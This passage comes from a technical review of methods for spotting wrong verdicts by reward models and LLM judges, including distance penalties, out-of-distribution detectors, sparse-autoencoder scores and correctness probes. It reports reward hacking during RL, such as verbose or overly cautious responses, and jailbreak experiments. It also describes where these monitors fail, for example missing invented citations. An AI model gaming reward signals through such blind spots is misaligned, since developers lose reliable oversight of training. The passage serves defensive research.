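The first term is the Bradley–Terry objective, and the second penalises information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the distribution for this input differs from ψ, a Gaussian centred at zero that is the same for every input. If ψ has a variance of 1, an entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response has a KL of 0 but carries no information. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL of 2.3. Training therefore tends to keep a property of the response only if it improves the preference predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, which β scales.

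The team tested this on four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on chatbot conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained the language model against each reward model. The reference set was the language model's responses from before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labelled the later responses as reward hacking if they were overly cautious, off target, verbose or repetitive.

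In InfoRM's embedding space, the responses with this label had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the other responses, for all four models on three sets of prompts. The two groups overlapped heavily when measured by Euclidean distance, and nearly all responses had cosine distances close to zero. In an ordinary reward model's embedding space, outliers did not reliably match the labels, although the evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot of the responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that their method applies only to InfoRM's compressed space.

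To discourage such responses during training, they subtract the distance from the reward:

$$r(x) - \gamma\, d(x)$$

In the toy evaluator, γ = 0.1 puts A (2.8) ahead of B (2.5), but C still ranks first at 24.5. C falls behind A only when γ exceeds about 0.36. The score and the distance both grow tenfold from B to C, so a penalty that is too weak fails however extreme the response becomes. Miao and colleagues show that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which lowers rewards where there is little supporting data.

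GPT-4 then compared responses from the resulting language models, with each pair presented in both orders. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the model trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won and lost. The models it was compared with were also trained with InfoRM, either without a penalty or with the standard KL penalty, which keeps the model's token probabilities close to their original values.

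| Language model | No penalty, helpfulness | No penalty, harmlessness | KL penalty, helpfulness | KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

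The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where some reward hacking remained without it. It added little on helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty did much worse, probably because it restricted the policy too tightly. Even without a penalty, InfoRM won more comparisons than it lost against three kinds of reward-model ensemble on all four language models. It was also 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, but the two models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data.

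GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and picked the winners, so any style that GPT-4 rates poorly would count against a model twice. The distances don't depend on GPT-4, though, so their link to the labels isn't circular.

Developers can also use this distance to monitor a whole training run. Miao and colleagues compute the share of responses whose distance has a chi-squared probability below 0.01. With an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop. Monitoring a run requires less accuracy than judging single responses, because a jump in the share is informative even if many individual flags are wrong. However, the team excludes extreme reference responses so that the rest look more Gaussian, and the share of ordinary responses that fall below the threshold may not be exactly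 1%.

### Modelling only acceptable text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, February 2026) used distance to detect harmful prompts. Safety classifiers usually learn from examples of harm, so new kinds of attack can get past them. The paper's method instead modelled only acceptable text and treated everything unusual as suspect.

Their detector, T3, doesn't use a safety model's activations. It uses three general-purpose text encoders, partly because earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model for a task breaks up the clusters that help to separate familiar from foreign text. The reference set contains about 40,000 ordinary prompts from three instruction datasets. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours, and another around the new prompt that reaches to its k nearest neighbours among the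 other test prompts. It then computes four numbers:

- **Precision:** whether the new prompt falls inside any reference ball.
- **Density:** how many reference balls contain it.
- **Recall:** what share of the reference prompts fall inside the new prompt's ball.
- **Coverage:** whether any reference prompt does.

The three encoders together produce twelve numbers. A standard outlier detector, fitted to the numbers from safe prompts, combines them into one score. Because recall and coverage depend on the other test prompts, the same prompt can get different scores in different batches.

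On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the best version of T3 reached an AUROC of 0.994. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2% of the safe prompts, compared with 52% for the best of the other moderation tools tested. T3 did worse when harmful prompts were worded like ordinary requests. On XSTest, which was built to contain such prompts, the same version had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard, a specialised safety classifier.

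The strong results may partly reflect the design of the test. The safe examples came from instruction datasets and the harmful ones from elsewhere, so a detector could separate them by recognising social media posts. A similar problem may affect T3's result on toxic text in 14 languages, where it reached an AUROC of about 0.98 after seeing only English reference prompts. The safe examples came from the same English collection as those prompts, so a detector that flagged all non-English text would also have done well.

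Ganguly and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to an evaluator's work, using the preferred responses from one of Anthropic's preference datasets as the reference set and trying to detect the rejected ones. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the reference set, where many of the preferred responses contain profanity. A simpler explanation is that both responses in a pair came from the same kind of source and had nearly identical embeddings, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so they were about equally typical and typicality couldn't identify the better one.

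### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues argue that distance methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, for two reasons. A network trained for one task may discard the information that marks an input as unfamiliar. Even if it keeps that information, the best way to measure distance depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which the developer hasn't seen.

To demonstrate the loss of information, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Telling those three classes apart doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

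Li and colleagues then estimated how much information larger networks lose. For four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and foreign images. Training on the foreign images gave it an advantage that no real detector has, but it still made errors on the harder sets of foreign images. The error stayed above 5% even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear detector could find differences that a linear one misses. However, the experiment does show that much of the relevant information is hard to recover.

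For the second reason, they reduced the embeddings to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best on the foreign images. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows that this problem remains even with a perfect model of the familiar data. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Measuring distance from the familiar mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Measuring it from a point far to the left gives 0.92, because distance then increases from left to right and no longer flags familiar inputs on the left. However, someone who has seen only familiar inputs has no reason to choose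 that point.

### How far rankings depend on the model

The best detector also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues compared 16 existing detectors and their own method, CORE, on five image classifiers, using eight sets of foreign images for each classifier. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small labelled images.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
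|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings scaled to length 1 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC 0.15 higher than plain Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-18, but 0.32 lower on ViT. Its AUROC on ViT was 0.448, which means that an unfamiliar image was closer to the reference set than a familiar one slightly more often than not.

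Architecture is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues used the full training set as the reference set for CIFAR-100, but only about 1% of it for ImageNet, or about 13 images per class. With the full ImageNet training set, the nearest-neighbour AUROC on ViT rose to 0.778. With 10%, it was 0.370, lower than with 1%, so adding reference data doesn't always help. The pooling method also differed between architectures.

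CORE splits an embedding z into a part along the weight vector w of the predicted class and a residual:

$$z_\parallel = \frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel$$

Only the first part affects the predicted class's logit. Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of familiar images in the same class tend to point in the same direction. CORE measures the cosine similarity between a new image's residual and its class's average residual, rescales this similarity and the energy score to a common range, and adds them. An image can therefore score as unfamiliar because its logits are low or its residual points in an unusual direction.

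CORE had the highest average AUROC of the 17 detectors, at 0.849. Going from 1% to 100% of the ImageNet reference data changed its results by at most 0.008. But on ResNet-18, a combination of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.877, compared with CORE's 0.821.

It isn't obvious how to apply CORE to evaluators. An LLM judge with a fixed set of verdict labels could use it much as an image classifier does, but a reward model has no classes, so there is no class average to compare with. Cosine similarity also ignores length. In the toy evaluator, A and the response at (14, −10) have residuals that point in the same direction, although one is 2.2 units long and the other 17.

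### Does distance predict wrong verdicts?

Li and colleagues' objection concerns whether an input comes from the training population, but a reasoning layer mainly needs to detect wrong verdicts. The evaluator's own embedding may be more useful for this than the objection suggests. A reward model computes its score from the embedding, so a property that doesn't affect the embedding can't change the score. This is the right result for unusual formatting that doesn't affect quality.

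This defence fails when the missing property does affect quality. Suppose none of the training comparisons involved invented citations, so the toy embedding contains no information about them. A polished answer with invented citations might get the embedding (1, 0.2), with a score of 1.2 and a squared distance of 0.8. Both numbers look normal even though the verdict is wrong. Distance can help detect when the evaluator is extrapolating, but it can't detect a bad response whose embedding resembles those of good ones. Training a policy against a distance penalty may therefore reduce only the errors that distance can detect.

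A large distance doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong, either, since C may really be an excellent response.

The evidence that distance predicts an evaluator's errors is so far indirect. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that distance is informative late in reinforcement learning, but GPT-4 labelled faults in the responses, not errors in the reward model's scores. A verbose answer would count as hacking even if the reward model had scored it low. Ganguly and colleagues tested whether distance identifies the rejected response in a preference pair, not whether an evaluator would misjudge the pair. The uncertainty from Xu and colleagues' distance-aware evaluator predicted errors within each benchmark, but it did not predict which dataset would have more errors.

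A developer can test this with a set of verdicts that have reference labels. The set should include the inputs that the reasoning layer selects, such as best-of-N winners and responses from late in training. The developer then computes the AUROC for separating wrong verdicts from correct ones by distance, both overall and within groups of cases that have the same source and similar score margins. If the AUROC is high overall but about 0.5 within these groups, distance doesn't help identify wrong verdicts once the source and margin are known.

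For preference verdicts, the developer can also measure how far the difference between the two responses' embeddings, z − z′, lies from the differences in the training pairs. As with the Bayesian head, subtracting cancels whatever the two responses share, so an unusual prompt that shifts both embeddings equally doesn't cause a false alarm.

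## What the size of activations and coefficients reveals

Measuring distance requires a stored reference set and often a covariance matrix. The length of the embedding is simpler to inspect:

$$\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2}$$

A developer still has to know which lengths are normal, but a single range is enough for that.

### Why unfamiliar images often give short vectors

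Image classifiers often produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) describes this pattern in a handwritten-digit classifier given Devanagari characters.

The difference appears to come from training. According to *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), a network at the start of training gives all images vectors of similar length. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that training then lengthens the vectors of the training images. Each logit is the product of a weight vector and the feature vector, so doubling the feature vector doubles the correct label's lead. With two labels, increasing the lead from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. If an unfamiliar image lacks the patterns the network has learned to respond to, its vector stays short.

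Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the vectors of unfamiliar images gather around one point, and used a vector's distance from that point to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If the point is the origin, this distance is the vector's length.

*Open-Set Recognition* reports that the length of the activation vector alone works well for detecting classes the network has never seen. Converting the logits to probabilities made detection worse, because the softmax removes much of the information about length.

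However, a short vector can have causes other than an unfamiliar input. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* notes that in face recognition, length also reflects image quality. The same paper warns that unrecognisable or deliberately manipulated images can activate a network strongly. A detector can also flag a familiar image because its vector is unusually long. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat.

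Length affects Mahalanobis distance too. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shrank the vectors of unfamiliar images without changing their directions. The detector accepted all of them as familiar when they were half their original length, and it even accepted a vector of zeros. A very short vector can be closer to the familiar average than a long one, whatever its direction.

Some developers train networks to increase the difference in length between the vectors of known and unknown inputs. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* introduced a loss that keeps the vectors of known classes above a minimum length and pushes those of sample unknowns towards zero. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) found that this training damages known classes that resemble the unknowns. In a small test with handwritten digits, the training also pulled the vectors for 1 and 9 towards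 zero.

The same paper found that the classifier was more accurate on classes with longer average vectors, which suggests a link between vector length and correct classification. But accuracy was measured at a fixed rejection threshold, so a class with short vectors may do worse only because the classifier rejects more of its images.

The Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the explanation for images doesn't carry over. Training favours a large difference, which doesn't require either embedding to be long. Unfamiliar responses could have short, normal or long embeddings, so a developer should check for both unusually short and unusually long ones. Most language models also rescale the activation just before the last layer, which makes its length nearly constant, so the developer has to measure the length before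 that step.

### Splitting a score into contributions

In the toy evaluator, training responses are typically about 1.5 units long. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, about 1% are longer than 3.7. The table gives the lengths of the three candidates and of the response with the same score as A, and splits each score into the parts from z₁ and z₂.

| Response | Embedding | Length | From z₁ | From z₂ | Score |
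|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| C | (0, 30) | 30 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Same score as A | (14, −10) | 17 | 14 | −11 | 3.0 |

A threshold of 3.7 flags C and the response at (14, −10). It misses B, which is exactly as long as A.

The contributions show what length misses. Any linear score is a sum of weights times activations:

$$r = \sum_j \theta_j z_j$$

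The developer can compare each coefficient zⱼ with its own training range. B's score comes entirely from z₂, which is 8.5 standard deviations from its average, while A's comes from z₁, which is only 2.1 from its average.

We can also test whether a verdict depends on such an extreme value. Among the 200 responses in the toy training set, the largest z₁ would typically be about 3.9 and the largest z₂ about 1. If we limit every entry to that range and recompute the scores, A stays at 3.0 while B and C both fall to 1.1, so A now ranks first. This change shows that the preference for B or C depends on a single coefficient far larger than any in the training data. The limited score isn't necessarily a better estimate of quality, because quality may keep rising beyond the range of the training data.

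*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) makes a similar argument about image classifiers. It uses "typical set" for the region where a feature's values concentrate, and argues that a network is less familiar with values more extreme than these because they received less attention in training.

ReAct caps activations before computing the energy of an image. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared it with other detectors on three ImageNet classifiers. Capping raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 0.72 to 0.79 on ViT, from 0.84 to 0.87 on ResNet-50 and from 0.78 to 0.83 on Swin. More drastic changes to the activations were less reliable. ASH, which removes most activations and can rescale the rest, reached 0.89 on ResNet-50 but only 0.52 on ViT and 0.45 on Swin. DICE keeps only the weights that contribute most on the training data,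 and its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.84.

Checking an embedding's entries one at a time fails when an unusual property is spread over many of them. If an embedding has 100 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an input raises every entry by 1, no single entry looks unusual. But along the direction that combines all 100 equally, the input has moved by 10 standard deviations. A useful check therefore has to measure along the right directions, which are rarely those of the individual entries.

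### What a sparse autoencoder measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn these directions from the network's activations. In its basic form, it computes coefficients c from an activation z and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + b), \qquad \hat z = Dc$$

Each column dᵢ of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and cᵢ is that feature's coefficient. An SAE has many more features than the activation has entries. One for the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for activations with 4,096 entries. Training minimises

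$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero, so the SAE describes each activation with a few features.

The number of active features measures how many pieces the SAE uses to describe an activation. The size of each coefficient measures how strongly that feature is present, and the reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the chosen features cannot explain.

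For a reward model with a linear head, an SAE trained on the activation that the head reads also divides the score into contributions:

$$r = \sum_i c_i\,(\theta^\top d_i) + \theta^\top(z - \hat z)$$

A feature with a large coefficient contributes nothing to the score if its direction is perpendicular to θ. The last term is the part of the score the features don't explain. If two responses differ in this term by more than the margin between their scores, the features can't account for the verdict.

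Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the readings into what they call an energy score. (It is unrelated to the energy that developers compute from logits.) In the notation used here, the score is

$$F = \frac{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i c_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i fires. The logarithm measures how much more surprising it is for the feature to fire than not to fire, so rare features add the most.

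Suppose that one input has the median error and two active features, one with a coefficient of 2 and p = 0.2, the other with a coefficient of 1 and p = 0.1. Its score is

$$1 + 2\log 4 + \log 9 = 1 + 2.8 + 2.2 = 6.0$$

Another input has 1.5 times the median error. It activates the first feature equally strongly, along with two rare features that have coefficients of 1 and p = 0.01 and 0.001. Its score is

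$$1.5 + 2\log 4 + \log 99 + \log 999 = 1.5 + 2.8 + 4.6 + 6.9 = 15.8$$

Most of the increase comes from the rare features. The larger error adds only 0.5.

A feature that fires on more than half of the training examples has a negative weight, so it lowers the score. If the first input also activated a feature with p = 0.7 and a coefficient of 2, its score would fall from 6.0 to 4.3. The formula doesn't account for the usual size of a feature's coefficient, so it is poor at detecting common features at extreme strength. If an SAE for the toy evaluator had one feature for positive values of z₂, and that feature fired on half of the training responses, its weight would be log 1 = 0 and C's coefficient of 30 would add nothing to the score. The developer would have to check the coefficient's range separately.

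### The typo experiments

It is hard to be sure that a text is unfamiliar to a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was divided into tokens. They trained an SAE for each of the model's eight layers, then added typos to the text by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with ones nearby on the keyboard or changing capitalisation. They added at most one typo per word and kept the text the same length.

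The number of different active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the sixth layer had nearly 30% more active features than on the original text.

The table shows how well three measures separated stories with typos from clean ones, with AUROC as the measure.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
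| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE's advantage over Mahalanobis distance is modest, but the two measures had a correlation of only −0.07 at the 20% level, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

At the 80% level, a threshold two standard deviations above the average for familiar text accepted 97.7% of the clean samples and flagged 99.8% of those with typos. The best threshold depends on the kind of unfamiliar text, which a developer may not know in advance.

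Two SAEs trained on the same data with different random starting weights usually learn different features, which could make such a score arbitrary. But when Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three new sets of starting weights, the distributions of scores were nearly the same. They also found that fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring texts with typos reduced its later errors on texts with typos more than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring ones. This suggests that the score partly reflects epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce.

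The energy scores for clean stories and stories with typos overlapped more on Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably seen many typos in training, than on the small model. Llama's average score was 772 on clean stories and 859 on stories with typos in 80% of words.

Typos also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words in the questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano's fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its reasoning often suggested that it had detected the typos. The number of active features in Llama rose as its accuracy fell.

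Some of Llama's large drop may be due to memorised questions. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models have seen in training, its accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of words, and the number of active features rose by about 10%. These results also compare averages at different typo rates, so they don't show that, among questions with equally many typos, the ones that activated more features were more often answered wrongly. A reasoning layer would need that evidence to decide which verdict to distrust.

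### How other SAE detectors compare

Other detectors from 2026, most of them built for images, use top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. The number of active features is then nearly constant, so these detectors can't use it as a signal and use the features in other ways.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, prefer this design because an SAE with a penalty can weakly activate many features on an unfamiliar image, which they believe obscures the pattern. Suresh and colleagues use this spread of activity as their signal, so the best kind of SAE depends on what the detector measures.

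Oh and colleagues found that in the vision model ViT, an unfamiliar image activates the typical features of its predicted class, but more weakly than real members of that class do. Their detector scales the coefficients of the predicted class's main features to sum to 1 and measures how much the resulting profile differs from the class average, so it doesn't use the difference in strength directly.

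In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) also ignore overall strength. They measure the cosine similarity between an image's coefficients and the average coefficients of its predicted class, then average it over several layers. Using several layers worked better than using only the last, because some kinds of unfamiliar image were easier to recognise in earlier layers.

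Shin and Kim found that activation strength differed less when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training classes. Such images activated the features of their predicted class much as familiar ones did. Their method, PLUS, therefore takes the 16 most active features of each class, measures Mahalanobis distance using only the directions of those features, and adds the result to another detector's score. This improved all 18 detectors they tested, on all seven networks, for images that resembled the training classes. Sixteen randomly chosen SAE features gave almost no improvement, so the benefit depends on choosing features that matter for the class.

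*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a way to detect unfamiliar text using Google's Gemma 2 models. For each layer, the method averages each feature's coefficient over the text, removes features that fire too often to be informative, and keeps the 10 strongest. It then counts how often each feature in one layer occurs with each feature in the next layer on familiar texts. A new text gets a high score if its pairs of features were rare in those counts. Coefficient size affects only which features make the top 10.

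The strongest alternative tested was a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is under the original language model and under a copy fine-tuned on familiar text. The SAE method avoids this fine-tuning but needs an SAE for every layer.

The table compares average AUROCs, or the range over several tests. "Best alternative" is the strongest other detector in the same comparison. For PLUS, it is the variant of Mahalanobis distance to which Shin and Kim added their signal.

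| Study | Model | Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | SAE method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Small GPT-2 | Stories, typos in 20% of words | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| Shaheen and Mendelson | Gemma 2 2B | Newsgroup posts, four other text collections | 0.917–0.985 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Shaheen and Mendelson | Gemma 2 2B | One news topic, three other topics | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
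| Shaheen and Mendelson | Gemma 2 2B | Requests to an assistant, unsupported requests | 0.739 | 0.866 |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | ViT | ImageNet, eight other image sets | 0.924 | 0.894 |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet, eight other image sets | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Oh and colleagues | ViT | ImageNet, five other image sets | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| Shin and Kim | ViT | ImageNet, five other image sets | 0.880 | 0.876 |

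The averages depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. Three of the eight image sets in Karmacharya and colleagues' test contain handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without those three, their method still has the highest average on ViT, at 0.889. On ResNet-50 it averages 0.840, slightly below the 0.843 from using the largest logit alone.

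Oh and colleagues' method had a slightly lower AUROC than the best alternative, but when set to accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 41.0% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 43.4% for the alternative.

SAE features may be too coarse to tell similar text inputs apart. The assistant requests in the text results came from a collection with 150 narrowly defined purposes, and Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that many of these purposes activate the same features. Evaluators may have a similar problem, because two answers to the same prompt often differ only in a detail, such as one wrong step.

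Some of the method's apparent mistakes on news topics were reasonable. When business news was the familiar topic, the technology articles that the method rated most familiar were mainly about company earnings. These articles were labeled unfamiliar, but a model that handles business news well could probably handle them too.

### From unfamiliar inputs to wrong verdicts

None of these five SAE studies tested a reward model or an LLM judge. The nearest evidence about individual failures comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model fulfil requests it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues gave 9,938 of them to Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% succeeded. Successful prompts tended to activate more features at their final token than unsuccessful ones. A detector that used only the number of additional features correctly predicted the outcome for 67.8% of the prompts, a modest gain over the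 54% achieved by always predicting failure. Complying with a harmful request is also a different kind of error from preferring the worse of two answers.

These scores are also difficult to use with an evaluator in practice. Like CORE, the three image methods need a predicted class, so they cannot be used with reward models. An LLM judge with fixed verdict labels does predict a class, but the cases where the first response is better may share few features. An SAE trained on the original language model may also reconstruct an evaluator's activations poorly, because fine-tuning has changed them. The reconstruction error would then be high even on familiar responses, and the developer would need to retrain the SAE on the evaluator.

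Response length could also distort the results. More features can fire in a long answer, so a count over the whole text can rise even when the answer isn't unusual. The typo experiments avoided this by keeping length fixed, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning may learn to write longer answers. A developer should compare responses of similar length or use an average per token.

The energy score may also rise because of rare features that have no effect on the reward, such as those activated when a response quotes a poem in an unusual dialect. A reward model that has learned to prefer confident language may give a wrong verdict using only common features at ordinary strength, and none of the three readings would reveal the error. For a reward model with a linear head, a more relevant score would weight each feature's rarity by its contribution to the margin, which is cᵢ(θᵀdᵢ) for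 one response minus the same quantity for the other. This score would exclude the dialect features but still fail to detect the preference for confident language.

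## Probes trained to predict whether a verdict is correct

Measures of unfamiliarity miss the mistakes that a judge makes on familiar inputs. A developer who has verdicts labeled correct or incorrect can instead train a probe to predict from the judge's activations whether a verdict is correct.

### How to train a correctness probe

*Calibrating LLM Judges* uses a simple recipe. The developer runs the judge on labelled cases, saves the activation h at the last token, and sets y to 1 if the verdict was correct and to 0 if it was wrong. The probe is a linear function of the activation, and training minimises the Brier score:

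$$\hat y = w^\top h + b, \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

A linear function can go below 0 or above 1, so the researchers clipped the probe's output to that range. They used validation data to choose which layer to probe. Middle layers worked best, such as layer 16 in the judges with 8 billion parameters. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on models answering questions, and the linear ones performed best.

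The judge is instructed to mention any doubts in its reasoning, so the activation at the last token can reflect hedges in the text as well as information that isn't in the text.

A probe needs correctness labels and enough wrong verdicts to learn from, whereas distance scores need only a sample of familiar inputs. But a probe can learn that a common kind of input leads to errors. Suppose a judge often picks padded answers over better short ones. Padded answers are common, so their distance from the training data is normal, but the probe can learn to lower its confidence in those verdicts if the activations contain information about padding. The probe can't detect errors that the activations contain no information about, such as a failure to notice invented citations. It also inherits any bias in the labels.

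### Results for eight judges

The researchers tested Llama judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and a Qwen judge with 32 billion. They tested each in an ordinary version and a J1 version fine-tuned for judging. They also tested Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, which activate only part of the network for each token.

The probes were trained on 4,000 response pairs from the Preference Proxy Evaluation (PPE) dataset. Half came from PPE Preference, which contains human choices between chatbot answers, and half from PPE Correctness, which pairs right and wrong answers to questions about mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. The researchers compared the probes with stated confidence and with agreement among ten samples. They tested all three on other PPE pairs and on two datasets not used in training, JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench.

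The table gives the ECE for the two J1 Llama judges. The accuracies come from the runs with stated confidence, and those for PPE Correctness are simple averages over its five benchmarks.

| Judge | Test set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 Llama 70B | PPE Correctness | 72.9% | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| J1 Llama 70B | PPE Preference | 66.5% | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
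| J1 Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 66.9% | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| J1 Llama 70B | RewardBench | 94.4% | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| J1 Llama 8B | PPE Correctness | 60.2% | 0.213 | 0.261 | 0.069 |
| J1 Llama 8B | PPE Preference | 60.5% | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.066 |
| J1 Llama 8B | JudgeBench | 54.9% | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| J1 Llama 8B | RewardBench | 84.4% | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |

On PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every judge except GPT-OSS-20B. On PPE Preference, agreement had a slightly lower ECE than the probe for the two Qwen judges. On RewardBench, the probe had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all eight judges.

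The probe also takes far less compute than agreement, because it adds only one dot product to a single judgement. However, the developer needs access to the judge's activations, so the probe can't be used with judges available only through a commercial API. It may also need retraining whenever the judge changes.

### Why a probe carries over its training accuracy

The probe did badly on RewardBench because its average confidence depends on how accurate the judge was on the training pairs. The Brier loss is lowest when b makes the average prediction on the training data equal the share of correct verdicts there, ȳ. On a new population, ignoring the cut-offs at 0 and 1, the average prediction is

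$$\bar y_{\text{train}} + w^\top(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{train}})$$

where the μ are average activations. The judge's accuracy on the new population doesn't appear in this formula. Average confidence changes only if the activations shift along w, and it ends up correct only if the shift happens to match the change in accuracy.

J1 Llama 8B was right on about 60% of the PPE pairs and 84.4% of the RewardBench pairs. ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so an ECE of 0.190 on RewardBench means that the probe's average confidence there was at least 0.65. The average was equal to this minimum if the probe was underconfident throughout. The same calculation puts the average on JudgeBench at 0.68 or less. The probe's average confidence was therefore probably similar on RewardBench and JudgeBench, although the judge's accuracy differed by 30 percentage points.

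Stated confidence also changed little, averaging about 0.84 on RewardBench and at most 0.81 on JudgeBench. Its excellent ECE on RewardBench seems to be mostly luck, since the judge's usual stated confidence matched its accuracy there. *Calibrating LLM Judges* also attributes the result to overconfidence that looks like good calibration on an easy dataset, and argues that the probe's conservative estimates are useful when errors have serious consequences. But a reasoning layer that relied on this probe would treat many correct verdicts as unreliable.

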